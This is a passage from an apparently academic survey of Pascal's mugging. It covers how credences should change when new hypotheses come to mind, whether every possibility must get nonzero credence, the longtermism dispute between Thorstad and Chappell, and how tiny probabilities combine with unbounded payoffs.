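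Earman thought this was a defect. In science, each later theory would start with a smaller prior, until a new one had hardly any chance against its established rivals just because it came late. He also doubted that shaving off could describe a scientific revolution, in which the whole range of possibilities changes. His complaint about lateness also applies to Pascal. The Seventh Dimension might get a larger prior if Pascal thinks of it first than if he thinks of it after 9,000 other stories, though the order has no bearing on whether it exists.

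Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic doubt. To make sense of "none of the above", a person seems to need some grasp of all the possibilities, so that she can subtract the ones she has considered. But she cannot describe the rest, and it is unclear that she has any grasp of them. They concede that people can have credences in very vague propositions, and that a catch-all might be one of these, but they see no good argument that rationality requires everyone to have such a credence. Pascal can think "or he is up to something else", but it is harder to find a reason to give this a credence of 0.01 instead of 0.1 or 0.0001. Shimony himself advised against giving the catch-all a number.

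### Keeping the old ratios

A person without a catch-all has to take the newcomer's credence from the hypotheses already on her list. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that she keep the ratios among the old hypotheses fixed. If A and B are rival hypotheses on the old list, and Cr⁺ stands for her credences after her awareness has grown, then

Cr⁺(A) / Cr⁺(B) = Cr(A) / Cr(B)

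This amounts to running conditionalization backwards. When awareness growth adds a possibility, the old ones scale down by a common factor instead of up.

Suppose Pascal has no catch-all and gives a credence of 2/3 to the man being a robber and 1/3 to his being a beggar, the same two-to-one ratio as before. To make room for a new hypothesis with a credence of 0.000001, he multiplies both credences by 0.999999.

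| Hypothesis | With a catch-all, before | With a catch-all, after | Without a catch-all, before | Without a catch-all, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | 0.66 | 0.66 | 2/3 | 0.666666 |
| Beggar | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1/3 | 0.333333 |
| Operator of the Seventh Dimension | not considered | 0.000001 | not considered | 0.000001 |
| Something else | 0.01 | 0.009999 | not considered | not considered |

With or without the catch-all, the robber remains twice as probable as the beggar, so shaving off satisfies reverse Bayesianism too.

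Karni and Vierø derive their rule from assumptions about preferences. The idea is that discovering a new possibility should not change what a person prefers supposing that one of the old possibilities is true. The philosopher Richard Bradley argues similarly about belief, using an example that Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2021) sets out with numbers. Someone gives a credence of 0.4 to cold rain tomorrow and 0.1 to cold snow, then realizes that it might be misty instead. She has to give mist some credence, but the possibility of mist gives her no reason to think that rain is now less than four times as probable as snow.

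Philosophers call this an expansion, because mist was not on the old list. A refinement splits a possibility that was already on the list. If she gives 0.2 to cold and cloudy weather and then realizes that the air might be humid or dry, Bradley would have her split the 0.2 between a humid and a dry version, so that the total stays the same.

### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Mist is an easy case because it favors neither rain nor snow. Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less probable relative to their being warm friends. The ratio between the probabilities of two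 of his old hypotheses has changed, and this seems perfectly reasonable.

Refinements can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a woman knows that her local cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Because she speaks both languages poorly, she then considers whether the dialogue will be easy or difficult. She expects easy dialogue because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy dialogue with thrillers. A thriller therefore becomes more probable for her, although she has learned nothing new about tonight's film.

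A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that she should have expected a simple film all along, and is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have made the inference until it occurred to her that dialogue can make a film difficult. A defender could also say that the change happens in two stages, and that the ratios stay fixed when she becomes aware of the new possibility and change afterwards, when she learns something. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens at the later stage to explain what she learns. They suggest that the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses should stay fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing them.

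Mahtani argues that even this more modest rule fails, using two cases with the same structure. In one, a guest is staying in a flat with his friend Bob, who is a tenant, and Bob's landlord. He hears someone singing in the shower and gives a probability of 0.5 to the singer being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. Bob is the only tenant he has thought of, so he also gives 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then he realizes there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally probable, the other tenant gets a probability of 0. It seems better to preserve only the ratio between Bob and the landlord. He might then give each of them 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, which raises the probability of a tenant to 0.6.

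In the other case, a person is about to see someone toss a fair ten-pence coin. She gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Then she realizes that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If she reasoned as the guest did, she would give heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2, and conclude that a fair coin is more likely to land tails than heads. She should instead leave heads at 0.5 and divide the 0.5 for tails between the lion and Stonehenge. Mahtani concludes that no restriction on the form of the rule can give the right answer in both cases.

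Pascal faces a similar choice. Suppose his credence that the man had magic powers was one in a quadrillion when wizards were the only magical beings he had thought of. When he then thinks of Operators of the Seventh Dimension, he could divide that credence between wizards and Operators, as in the Stonehenge example, or conclude that magic is more probable than he had thought, as in the example of the other tenant. Which he should do depends on how he arrived at the original figure. If he based it on how often claims of magic turn out to be true, thinking of a new kind of magician gives him no reason to raise it. If he considered only how probable wizards were, the figure may be too low because it left out other magical beings.

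Some theorists have tried to repair or extend the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized the original model so that a discovery can also rule out possibilities a person had taken seriously. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani by distinguishing between revising the possibilities a person considers and extending her beliefs to cover them. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that philosophers need a theory of how the possibilities change before they can state a rule for the credences. That may save some version of reverse Bayesianism, but much of the problem must then be solved before the rule can be applied.

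Mahtani argues that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts that he is a tenant too. A guest on his first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised, but one who had often stayed in the same small flat and never heard of another tenant would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so Mahtani attributes the difference to attitudes they already had. On one account of credence, a person has a credence in a proposition if she is disposed to bet on it in a certain way when someone brings it to her attention.

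If this is right, Pascal may have been closer to the ideal agent than he seemed. The appearance of an Operator would have astonished him at any time in his life, and he would never have bet his wallet on one at ordinary odds. So his credence was very low all along, and considering the idea need not change it. Mahtani does not extend this account to radically new concepts, but the mugger's story may not contain any, since it combines a powerful being, a distant place and a promise, all of which Pascal already knew about.

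### Old evidence for a new hypothesis

A new hypothesis can have a low prior and still become the most probable one if it explains the evidence already seen. Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate this with a food inspector who visits a restaurant. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20 percent if it does not. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she thought the two equally likely before the tests, she should now think a careless kitchen about 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one.

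But a careless kitchen would still produce five positive results with a probability of only 0.00032, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would have made all five positives certain. Without ordering a sixth dish, she gives this new hypothesis a prior as if she had considered it from the start, then updates it on the five results. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 1 / 0.00032, or 3,125, times as probable as a careless kitchen.

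She cannot get her prior from the likelihoods. If her prior for contaminated strips were a millionth of her prior for a careless kitchen, the careless kitchen would still be 320 times as probable after the tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the choice of prior to what Earman called "arational" considerations, which lie outside the Bayesian rules. The Seventh Dimension explains nothing that Pascal has seen, so his credence in it depends almost entirely on his prior.

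Wenmackers and Romeijn call their approach open-minded Bayesianism. They agree with Shimony that the catch-all should have no definite probability, which avoids Earman's worry about using it up. As a result, a person can only compare the hypotheses she has considered, or say how probable each would be if one of them were true. The inspector can still see which explanation her results support best, but Pascal doesn't get the unconditional probability he needs to multiply by the number of happy days.

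Suppose he gives the Seventh Dimension a credence of one in a million on the assumption that the truth is on his list. If he is nearly sure that it is on the list, his unconditional credence is also about one in a million. If he instead gives the catch-all 0.999, his unconditional credence is one in a billion. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their framework does not determine which credence he should have.

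Their way of crediting new hypotheses with old evidence has another drawback. In standard Bayesian models, if a person's list of hypotheses includes the true one, her predictions are guaranteed to come to agree with it as evidence accumulates. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that open-minded Bayesianism loses this guarantee, because people can keep devising false hypotheses to fit the data they already have. The paper's remedy is to limit the credit that a new hypothesis can gain from past evidence. Pascal has reason to be just as careful. If a mugger adds that Operators never reveal themselves, his story fits everything Pascal has ever seen, but the addition should not make the story more probable.

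### How large the newcomer's share must be

Philosophers have justified conditionalization by arguing that anyone who updates in another way should expect to make worse decisions or have less accurate credences. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, examines what six such arguments imply when a person becomes aware of a new possibility instead of gaining new evidence.

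Several arguments for how to update credences begin with a plan for responding to whatever might happen. A person can plan what to believe if she sees a light in the window, but she can't consciously plan what to believe if she first thinks of the Seventh Dimension, because making that plan involves thinking of it. Pettigrew suggests treating the plan as a disposition, which she can have without being aware of it. But to work out how well the plan will serve her, she would still need credences about which possibilities will occur to her, and she has none.

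Other arguments use a person's old credences to evaluate her new ones directly. In a refinement, they support leaving the old credences unchanged, which Pettigrew considers too strict. He imagines someone who knows nothing about his friend Jan's politics and has a credence of a third in each of three possibilities, that she is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If he then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, he might reasonably give a quarter to each of the four positions, as he would have if he had known about them all from the start. His credence that Jan is a liberal would then rise from a third to a half.

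In an expansion, a person cannot use their old credences to evaluate the new ones, because the old credences do not cover the newly discovered possibility. Pettigrew concludes that in this case the arguments support nothing stronger than "Anything Goes", which permits any new credences that obey the laws of probability.

A Pascal without a catch-all could therefore give the Seventh Dimension a credence of 0.4, leaving 0.4 for the robber and 0.2 for the beggar. Reverse Bayesianism would allow this because the robber would still be twice as probable as the beggar. This Pascal should then hand over his wallet for a promise of three happy days, whereas Bostrom's Pascal needed more than 10 quadrillion. Keeping the old ratios fixed does not favor either Pascal's credence over the other's. A catch-all of 0.01 would rule out 0.4, but it would allow both one in a million and one in 10 quadrillion.

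The mugger needs a lower bound on Pascal's credence to argue that one in 10 quadrillion is too low. The catch-all provides only an upper bound, and reverse Bayesianism provides no bound, so neither rule supports his argument. Whether Pascal's credence must exceed zero is a separate dispute.

Pettigrew divided credence equally in the example of Jan because the person had no information about how common the different positions were. That reason doesn't apply to Pascal, who knows a good deal about robbers and beggars and has never met an Operator. If he divided his credence equally anyway, he would put the robber, the beggar and the Operator at a third each, and would hand over his wallet for a promise of four happy days. The result would depend on how he drew up the list, because dividing robbers into armed and unarmed would reduce the Operator's share to a quarter.

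Some Bayesians hold that a given body of evidence always supports exactly one set of credences. On their view, awareness growth poses no special problem, because a person who becomes aware of a new hypothesis should adopt the credences her evidence supports, whatever she believed before. There would then be a correct credence for Pascal to have in the Seventh Dimension, but he would still have to work it out, and the rules for awareness growth would not help him.

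A new possibility can also make a person less confident in everything else. Pettigrew's example is someone who hears for the first time that an evil demon may be deceiving him about the whole external world, and who stops trusting his earlier credences. Yudkowsky's mugger, who claims powers from outside the Matrix, might have this effect on a person who had never wondered whether the world was a simulation. Pettigrew thinks it can be rational for such a person to abandon his old credences and adopt others that fit his evidence. This permits the change but does not require him to choose credences that favor the mugger.

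### Thinking of a hypothesis and hearing it from someone

Adding a hypothesis to the list and getting new evidence can both change a person's credences, but only evidence comes with a likelihood ratio that determines how far the odds should move. The two are easy to confuse because they often happen together. Mahtani notes that an unfamiliar tone in the singing could make the guest think of another tenant and also make another tenant more probable. Someone who sees a Stonehenge coin learns that such coins exist, which they wouldn't learn by merely wondering about other designs.

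In the surprise party case, the man both thinks of a possibility he had overlooked and learns that a friend considered it worth mentioning. If she knows his partner well, her suggestion may be good evidence of a party. If he had thought of a party on his own, he could still have reduced his confidence in an affair, because a party would also explain the visit and the lie. Her suggestion might justify reducing that confidence further.

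When the stranger in the alley tells Pascal about the Seventh Dimension, he gives him both a new hypothesis and new evidence. Pascal can separate the two as the food inspector did, by asking what credence he would have given the story if he had thought of it himself before the stranger spoke, and then updating on the fact that the stranger told it. Suppose his prior was one in a million. If the stranger was twice as likely to tell the story if it were true as if it were false, Pascal's credence should rise to about two in a million, and if he was half as likely, it should fall to about one in two million.

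Pascal has to set the prior without letting how the man tells the story affect it. If he chooses a higher prior because the man seems sincere, and then raises his credence again for the same reason, he has counted the same evidence twice.

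## Whether every imaginable scenario must get some credence

Pascal could end the mugging by giving the story a credence of zero, because zero times any number of happy days is zero. The mugger replies that the story is possible and that whatever is possible deserves some credence, a principle philosophers call regularity. In the talk *Staying Regular?*, Alan Hájek lists more than a dozen philosophers and statisticians who have suggested or defended regularity, though he thinks it is false.

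### What is wrong with zero

The main argument for regularity is that a credence of zero is permanent. If Pascal's credence in H is zero, his credence in H together with any evidence E must be zero too, since two things cannot both be true more often than one of them is. Conditionalization then gives

Cr(H | E) = Cr(H & E) / Cr(E) = 0 / Cr(E) = 0

Suppose Pascal refuses to pay, and the mugger then halts the rain in mid-air and recites Pascal's private thoughts back to him. Suppose also that these events are 10^20 times as probable if the man is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension as if he is not. If Pascal's initial credence that the man is an Operator was one in 10 quadrillion, he should now think it 10,000 times as probable as not. But if his credence started at zero, it should stay there, whatever further miracles he sees.

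Regularity depends on what "possible" means, and Hájek considers several senses. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, yet anyone who understands it can reasonably give it zero credence. It is metaphysically possible that no thinking thing exists, but anyone who wonders whether this is so can be certain it is false, because they are thinking. Hiller and Hasan's mugger relies on metaphysical possibility, so his principle is too strong as he states it. Hájek finds it more plausible to require some credence only in propositions that a person is not certain are false. This weaker requirement still applies to Pascal, who admits that he cannot rule out the mugger's story.

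Conditionalization itself lowers some credences to zero. When Anna sees the lit window, her credence that the kitchen is dark drops to zero, and if she later suspects that she saw a reflection, conditionalization cannot raise it again. Some philosophers therefore prefer a rule devised by Richard Jeffrey, which allows evidence to have a credence slightly below 1. Easwaran (2014) sees no conflict with regularity if learning something also removes its opposite from the possibilities a person recognizes, because regularity then no longer applies to that opposite.

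### Darts and endless coin tosses

Even the more plausible version has a problem when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone throws a dart at random at a line. If every point had the same credence above zero, however small, the credences of enough points would add up to more than 1. So each point must get zero credence, and wherever the dart lands, it hits a point that had zero credence. This is awkward for expected utility theory as well. Hájek imagines a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart hits the exact midpoint. The ticket's expected value is zero, the same as having no ticket, even though it could win money and can't lose any.

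The philosopher David Lewis thought the answer was to use infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals do not save regularity. Let p be the probability that a fair coin, tossed forever, always lands heads. The first toss must land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and so must every later toss. If q is the probability that every later toss lands heads, then p = q/2.

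The argument then adds a second fair coin, whose first toss happens at the same moment as the first coin's second toss. The probability that the second coin always lands heads is p, because the starting time makes no difference. It is also q, because each of its tosses happens at the same time as one of the first coin's remaining tosses. So p equals q, and since p is also half of q, p equals p/2. Therefore p must be zero. It can't be a positive infinitesimal, because half of an infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal.

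Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, rejects the premise that the runs must be equally probable because they have the same structure. In the mathematical model, "heads from the first toss" matches one sequence, while "heads from the second toss" matches two, because the first toss could have gone either way. A defender of Williamson can reply that the descriptions differ but the physical processes are alike. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, set out a theory that combines infinitesimals with regularity, and answer Williamson's argument among others.

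Hájek also cites Alexander Pruss's proof that, for any fixed set of numbers used as probabilities, a large enough set of possibilities must include some with probability zero. Defenders of regularity can respond by adding more numbers, and its critics by adding more possibilities, which Hájek calls an arms race. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), he concludes that regularity is untenable as a rule of rationality and conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action.

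These examples do little to help Pascal, because a mugger has to tell his story in words. There are infinitely many possible stories, but someone could list them, shortest first, which nobody can do with the points on a line. Pascal could give the first story a credence of 1/4, the next 1/8, the next 1/16 and so on. Every story would have an ordinary credence above zero, and the total would never exceed 1/2. Pruss makes a related point about science in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021). He argues that endless coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice, and that ordinary probabilities can preserve "enough" regularity for the cases that do.

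### What the mugger needs from "it's possible"

If Pascal accepts regularity for stories, he has agreed to a credence above zero. The mugger then treats him as having also agreed that this credence is above some fixed floor and large enough to affect what he does. The argument from learning supports only a credence above zero.

No floor above zero can hold for every story, for the same reason that credences of one in a million would use up Pascal's catch-all. If rival stories each have a credence of at least f, there can be at most 1/f of them, or 10 quadrillion with a floor of one in 10 quadrillion. A mugger can exceed that with a single template, in which an Operator will give Pascal exactly one happy day, exactly two, exactly three, and so on without end. Whatever floor Pascal chooses, only finitely many of these stories can meet it.

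This limits the credences Pascal can hold at one time, before the mugger has made an offer. It does not refute the one in 10 quadrillion in Bostrom's dialogue, which is Pascal's credence in the single hypothesis that the man can and will keep any promise. Pascal could consistently keep that figure whether he hears a promise of ten days or of 10^18 days, because the mugger will make only one of these promises and Pascal never has to add together the full credence he would give each one after hearing it. If a larger promise should make him more doubtful, the reason must be what the promise reveals about the man.

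A credence is negligible for a decision if leaving it out would not change the choice, which depends partly on the size of the payoff it is multiplied by. Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion is negligible when the mugger promises 1,000 happy days but decisive when he promises 10^18. Some theorists would have Pascal ignore every probability below a threshold when choosing, which he could do without changing any of his credences.

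Pascal can therefore accept everything the argument from learning supports and still decline to state odds before he hears the offer, as the Pascal in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue does.

### Zero and infinitesimals

In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek argues that any assignment of probabilities leaves some genuine possibilities with a probability that is zero, infinitesimal or vague, or with no probability at all. His examples come from infinite sets, but Pascal could try to treat the mugger's claim in any of these ways.

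An infinitesimal credence would satisfy regularity and still justify keeping the wallet. Multiplied by 10^18 happy days, or by any other finite number, it gives an expected return smaller than a second of happiness. But it is almost as resistant to evidence as a credence of zero. The halted rain might be 10^20 times as probable if the mugger's story is true as if it is false, but an infinitesimal credence multiplied by 10^20 is still infinitesimal. The argument from learning therefore counts almost as strongly against an infinitesimal credence as against zero.

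Giving outlandish claims a credence of zero is known as the dogmatic solution. In a common version, a person gives zero credence to any scenario in which her choice affects an infinite amount of value, and gives finite scenarios less credence the larger their stakes. This appeals because she can keep her rule of choice unchanged. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has an unpalatable implication. On some theories, one should risk arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous prize. On others, one should pass up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On the rest, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. This result still applies to the dogmatist, but she hopes that her credences will keep her from ever facing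 the gambles where its implications are hard to accept.

Critics reply that a person should first work out what is likely and then decide what to do, whereas the dogmatist chooses her credence because she dislikes what a different one would have her do. Defenders answer that everyone does something similar. If all possible sequences of 100 coin tosses start out equally probable, then even after 99 heads the last toss is as likely to be tails as heads. To learn anything from the run of heads, a person must have favored simple patterns from the start, and she cannot justify that preference by experience without assuming it.

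The comparison supports less than the defenders want, because a preference for simple patterns still gives complicated ones some credence, so evidence can establish them. Someone who gives zero credence to an endless afterlife must remain certain that Heaven will end, even after waking up there and staying for ten thousand years. She might reasonably suspect that she has gone mad, but she could also have suspected that if she had started with a very low credence instead of zero.

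Another defense of assigning zero is that credences only describe a person's choices. On this view, zero means that she would never give up anything for a chance at the mugger's reward, not that she claims to know he is lying. This makes assigning zero less arrogant, but she can no longer use her zero credence to justify refusing, because it only describes the fact that she will refuse.

### No number at all

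Pascal might instead refuse to assign the story any probability. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who follows the philosopher Karl Popper, defends this response in *The Credence Assumption* (2021). He thinks probability is useful for things like poker and statistical models, but denies that a rational person must have a credence in every claim. He takes paradoxes such as Pascal's mugging as a sign that it is a mistake to look for one formula to settle every decision.

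The usual reply is that a person without credences exposes herself to Dutch books, sets of bets that are sure to lose money. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.9 that it will not. She will pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and 90 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.80 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

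Another argument uses accuracy instead of money. A credence's error score is the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. Her credences have a total score of 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.82, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would total only 0.5 either way, so she can know in advance that other credences would be more accurate.

Masrani answers that both arguments assume a person already has a number for each belief. They show that these numbers should obey the laws of probability, but they don't apply to someone who has no such numbers. He makes the same point about Cox's theorem, which is often cited as proof that rational belief must follow those laws. The theorem's first assumption is that a real number represents each belief.

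He is right about the Dutch book argument as it stands. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, likewise describes these arguments as meant to constrain the numerical values of credences, and a person can avoid the sure loss by declining to quote prices. How much the theorems prove is also disputable, since *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* points out that they can be interpreted in several ways.

The statistician Leonard Savage offered an argument that is harder to avoid. He showed that if a person's preferences between options satisfy certain conditions, she chooses as if she had credences, so the argument doesn't need to assume that she has them. One condition is that she can compare any two options, and Masrani would dispute it. He cites the objection that giving each belief a single number makes every pair of claims comparable in plausibility. Pascal may have no view on whether an Operator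 is more or less probable than a wizard or a minor god, and it is unclear why he should need one.

Masrani says that people facing an important decision think up options, discuss them and look for flaws in each, and he recommends doing this instead of using a formula. Pascal could raise Hiller and Hasan's doubt about why such a being would want his wallet, and walk away if he gets no good answer. This works well for the mugging, but it is less helpful to a town deciding how much to spend on protection against a flood that may come once in 500 years. Criticism can expose a bad estimate of the risk, but the town still needs some estimate to weigh against the cost.

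In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani also argues that the set of possible futures is infinite, so a calculation of the expected size of humanity's future can give any answer, depending on the assumptions. Critics have replied that a die can also fall in infinitely many ways, yet people sensibly give each face one chance in six. People can do this because they have sorted the ways into six groups and have reasons to treat the groups alike. It is easy to sort futures too, for example into those with human extinction before 2100 and those without, but it is much harder to find reasons for giving either group a particular probability.

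### A range of numbers

Pascal could have a range of credences instead of a single credence or none. Many philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, a set of credences represents a person's opinion better than any single credence. Suppose Pascal's set contains every number above zero up to one in 10 quadrillion. If the mugger promises 10^18 happy days, paying has an expected gain of 99 days at the top of the range, as in Bostrom's dialogue, and an expected loss of almost a full day toward the bottom.

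What he should do therefore depends on his decision rule as well as the range. Under a permissive rule, he may choose any option that is best according to some credence in the set, so he may either pay or refuse. Under a more cautious rule, which judges each option by its worst expected result, he must refuse. Neither rule ever requires him to pay, however large the promise, because the set always contains a credence small enough to make refusing better. He still satisfies regularity, because zero is not in the set.

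This depends on the range of credences having no lower limit above zero. If the lowest credence were one in 10^20, the mugger could promise 10^22 happy days, and paying would have the higher expected value on every credence in the range.

But Pascal cannot learn properly from evidence if his range reaches down toward zero. If the halted rain multiplies the odds by 10^20, the top of his range rises to 0.9999, but the bottom stays where it was, because the original set includes credences so small that they remain arbitrarily close to zero even after the increase. His range would then cover nearly everything from 0 to 1, and under the cautious rule he would still keep his wallet. A lower limit above zero would let him learn, but the mugger could then promise a reward large enough that the rule would require him to hand the wallet over.

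### Plagues, pints and the far future

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and, without appealing to magic, tells him that a secret organization is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity. "You ought to assign the idea some credence," he says, and this Pascal offers one in a billion. The mugger adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's ale also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish the only one that would work. Pascal gives this a credence of one in a million, assuming the disease story is true.

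Multiplied together, these probabilities come to one in a quadrillion. If a billion people are alive at any one time for the next billion years, about 10 quadrillion lives are at stake, and buying the mugger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99 percent likely to die out before then for some other reason. The mugger accepts this and cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still very good value for £2, so Pascal buys the pint.

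The mugger asked only for "some credence", and Pascal supplied figures that people use in conversation to mean "absurdly unlikely". He could as easily have said one in 10^15 for the disease and one in 10^12 for the brewery. The pint would then have saved an expected hundred-billionth of a life. His reasons for doubt were that strangers in pubs are poor sources and that breweries rarely make vaccines. These do not obviously favor one pair of numbers over the other, yet the choice between them determines whether Pascal buys the pint.

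As Pascal leaves, the mugger warns him that from now on the future of humanity will mug him at every moment. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents a story in which that shop's calming blue packaging keeps a future leader from a rash decision, and hopes the two stories cancel out. The mugger answers that two stories can both be possible without being equally probable, and that the smallest difference in probability decides the matter. That is true, but it also means the possibility of a crash gives Pascal no guidance until he has some reason to think one story is more probable.

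Philosophers disagree about whether similar reasoning supports longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. In December 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad criticized longtermists for answering doubts about their claims by giving those claims a "nontrivial" probability without offering new evidence. He cites a blogger who supposes a 0.01 percent chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. The expected number of people is then 10^48, so reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would be worth 10^28 lives.

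Thorstad's main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis. In the form that produces very high values, this is the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is now perhaps 10 to 20 percent a century, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad compares this to a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that less than one chance in 10^100. He argues that most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because each competes with countless others, and they cannot all be true.

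This argument against a universal floor is sound, but it does not show which claims must have tiny probabilities. The time of perils is much less specific than the time of carols, and people have reasons to bring it about, since they generally want to survive. Having four parts also need not make it very improbable. If each part had a probability of one in ten given the ones before it, the whole would have a probability of one in 10,000. For the whole to have a probability of one in 10^15, each part would need a probability of about one in 5,600.

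The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of those Thorstad criticized, replied that his point was about uncertainty between models and that he had not meant to argue for any particular probability. Suppose someone has 99 percent credence in a model on which preventing extinction is worth 1 unit of value, and 1 percent in a model on which it is worth a million. The models contribute 0.99 and 10,000 units to the expected value. Raising the credence in the high-stakes model to 2 percent nearly doubles the total, while the exact value on the low-stakes model hardly matters. Chappell concludes that critics do not defeat longtermism by showing that the time of perils is "probably false". He thinks they have to show that its probability is negligible, unless some other possibility with equally high stakes supports the opposite conclusion.

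Chappell's arithmetic is right. In this example, the high-stakes model contributes more than the other until its credence falls below about one in a million. But the 1 percent is itself an assumption, and Thorstad objects that people keep assuming such figures without justification. He adds that repeating the move quickly shrinks the estimate. If the blogger's 10^28 lives also depended on a dozen further assumptions, each with a 1 percent chance given the others, the figure would fall to 10^4.

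The remaining disagreement is about which probabilities to start from. Thorstad thinks that strong claims about the far future should have trivial probabilities until someone argues otherwise. Chappell objects that this treats one side's priors as the default. He reads Thorstad as confident that humanity will not settle other star systems within two thousand years, and he considers that a strong claim too. Chappell finds the time of perils hypothesis credible enough to take into account, but not the claims of Pascal's mugger. In cases like the mugger's, he is inclined to lower his credence in proportion to the astronomical stakes.

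## How small credences and unlimited payoffs combine

If Pascal lowers his credence in proportion to the stakes, as Chappell is inclined to do, a larger promise is worth no more to him than a smaller one. That protects him from a mugger who makes a single promise, but it may not if one payment buys many promises, because chances that are each worth almost nothing can add up to an infinite expected return.

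### One promise at a time

Let p(N) be Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver N happy days after promising them. If refusing brings nothing comparable, Pascal should pay when

p(N) × N > c

where c is the value of his wallet, one happy day in Bostrom's dialogue. The mugger needs an N large enough to satisfy this, and whether there is one depends on how p(N) changes as N grows.

The mugger's task is easiest if Pascal gives some fixed credence to the hypothesis that the mugger can and will deliver anything, as Bostrom's Pascal does with his one in 10 quadrillion. Any N above 10 quadrillion is then large enough.

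The mugger can also succeed if p(N) falls as N grows, but more slowly than 1/N. Suppose p(N) is 10^-16 divided by the square root of N. A promise of four times as many days is then half as credible, so its expected value doubles. The offer becomes worth taking once N exceeds 10^32. If p(N) falls exactly as fast as 1/N, p(N) × N is the same for every N, so if Pascal refuses one promise, he should refuse them all.

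A small credence in unlimited power can outweigh a much more skeptical view. Suppose Pascal is almost certain that the man's chance of delivering N days falls as fast as 1/N², but gives a credence of one in 10^100 to the hypothesis that the man can and will deliver anything. For modest promises this hypothesis makes no difference. For promises above 10^100 days, it is enough by itself to make paying worthwhile. To avoid this, Pascal has to lower his credence in unlimited power when he hears a larger number.

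### Many promises for one wallet

Suppose the mugger has infinitely many partners. The first promises Pascal one happy day, the second promises two, and so on, and Pascal can buy all the promises together by handing over his wallet. He thinks the partner who promises N days will deliver with probability k/N², where k is one in 10 quadrillion, so that promise has an expected value of k/N days. No promise is worth more than k days, and larger promises are worth less, so Pascal would turn down any partner who approached him separately.

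Together, the promises are worth

k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …)

The sum in brackets grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the next eight and so on. Pascal's expected return is therefore infinite.

But the total grows extremely slowly. The first 10^100 promises are together worth about 231k, or two billionths of a second of happiness. To bring the total to one day, the partners would have to continue to a number with about 4.3 quadrillion digits. A tower of five threes is larger than that, but the result depends entirely on promises far beyond anything in Pascal's experience.

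If the chance of delivery falls as k/N³, the promises are together worth k × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 1.64k, so Pascal can refuse all the partners at once.

| Chance of delivering N days | Value of that promise alone, in days | Value of all the promises together |
|---|---|---|
| k | kN, which grows without limit | infinite |
| k/√N | k√N, which grows without limit | infinite |
| k/N | k, whatever N is | infinite |
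| k/N² | k/N, which shrinks toward zero | infinite |
| k/N³ | k/N², which shrinks toward zero | about 1.64k |

The mugger cannot get the same result by making one promise and hiding its size. Pascal's expected return would then be an average over the promises the mugger might have made. If each promise would be worth less than the wallet once Pascal heard it, their average is worth less too. The total can become infinite only if one payment buys many promises or some individual promises are worth a great deal.

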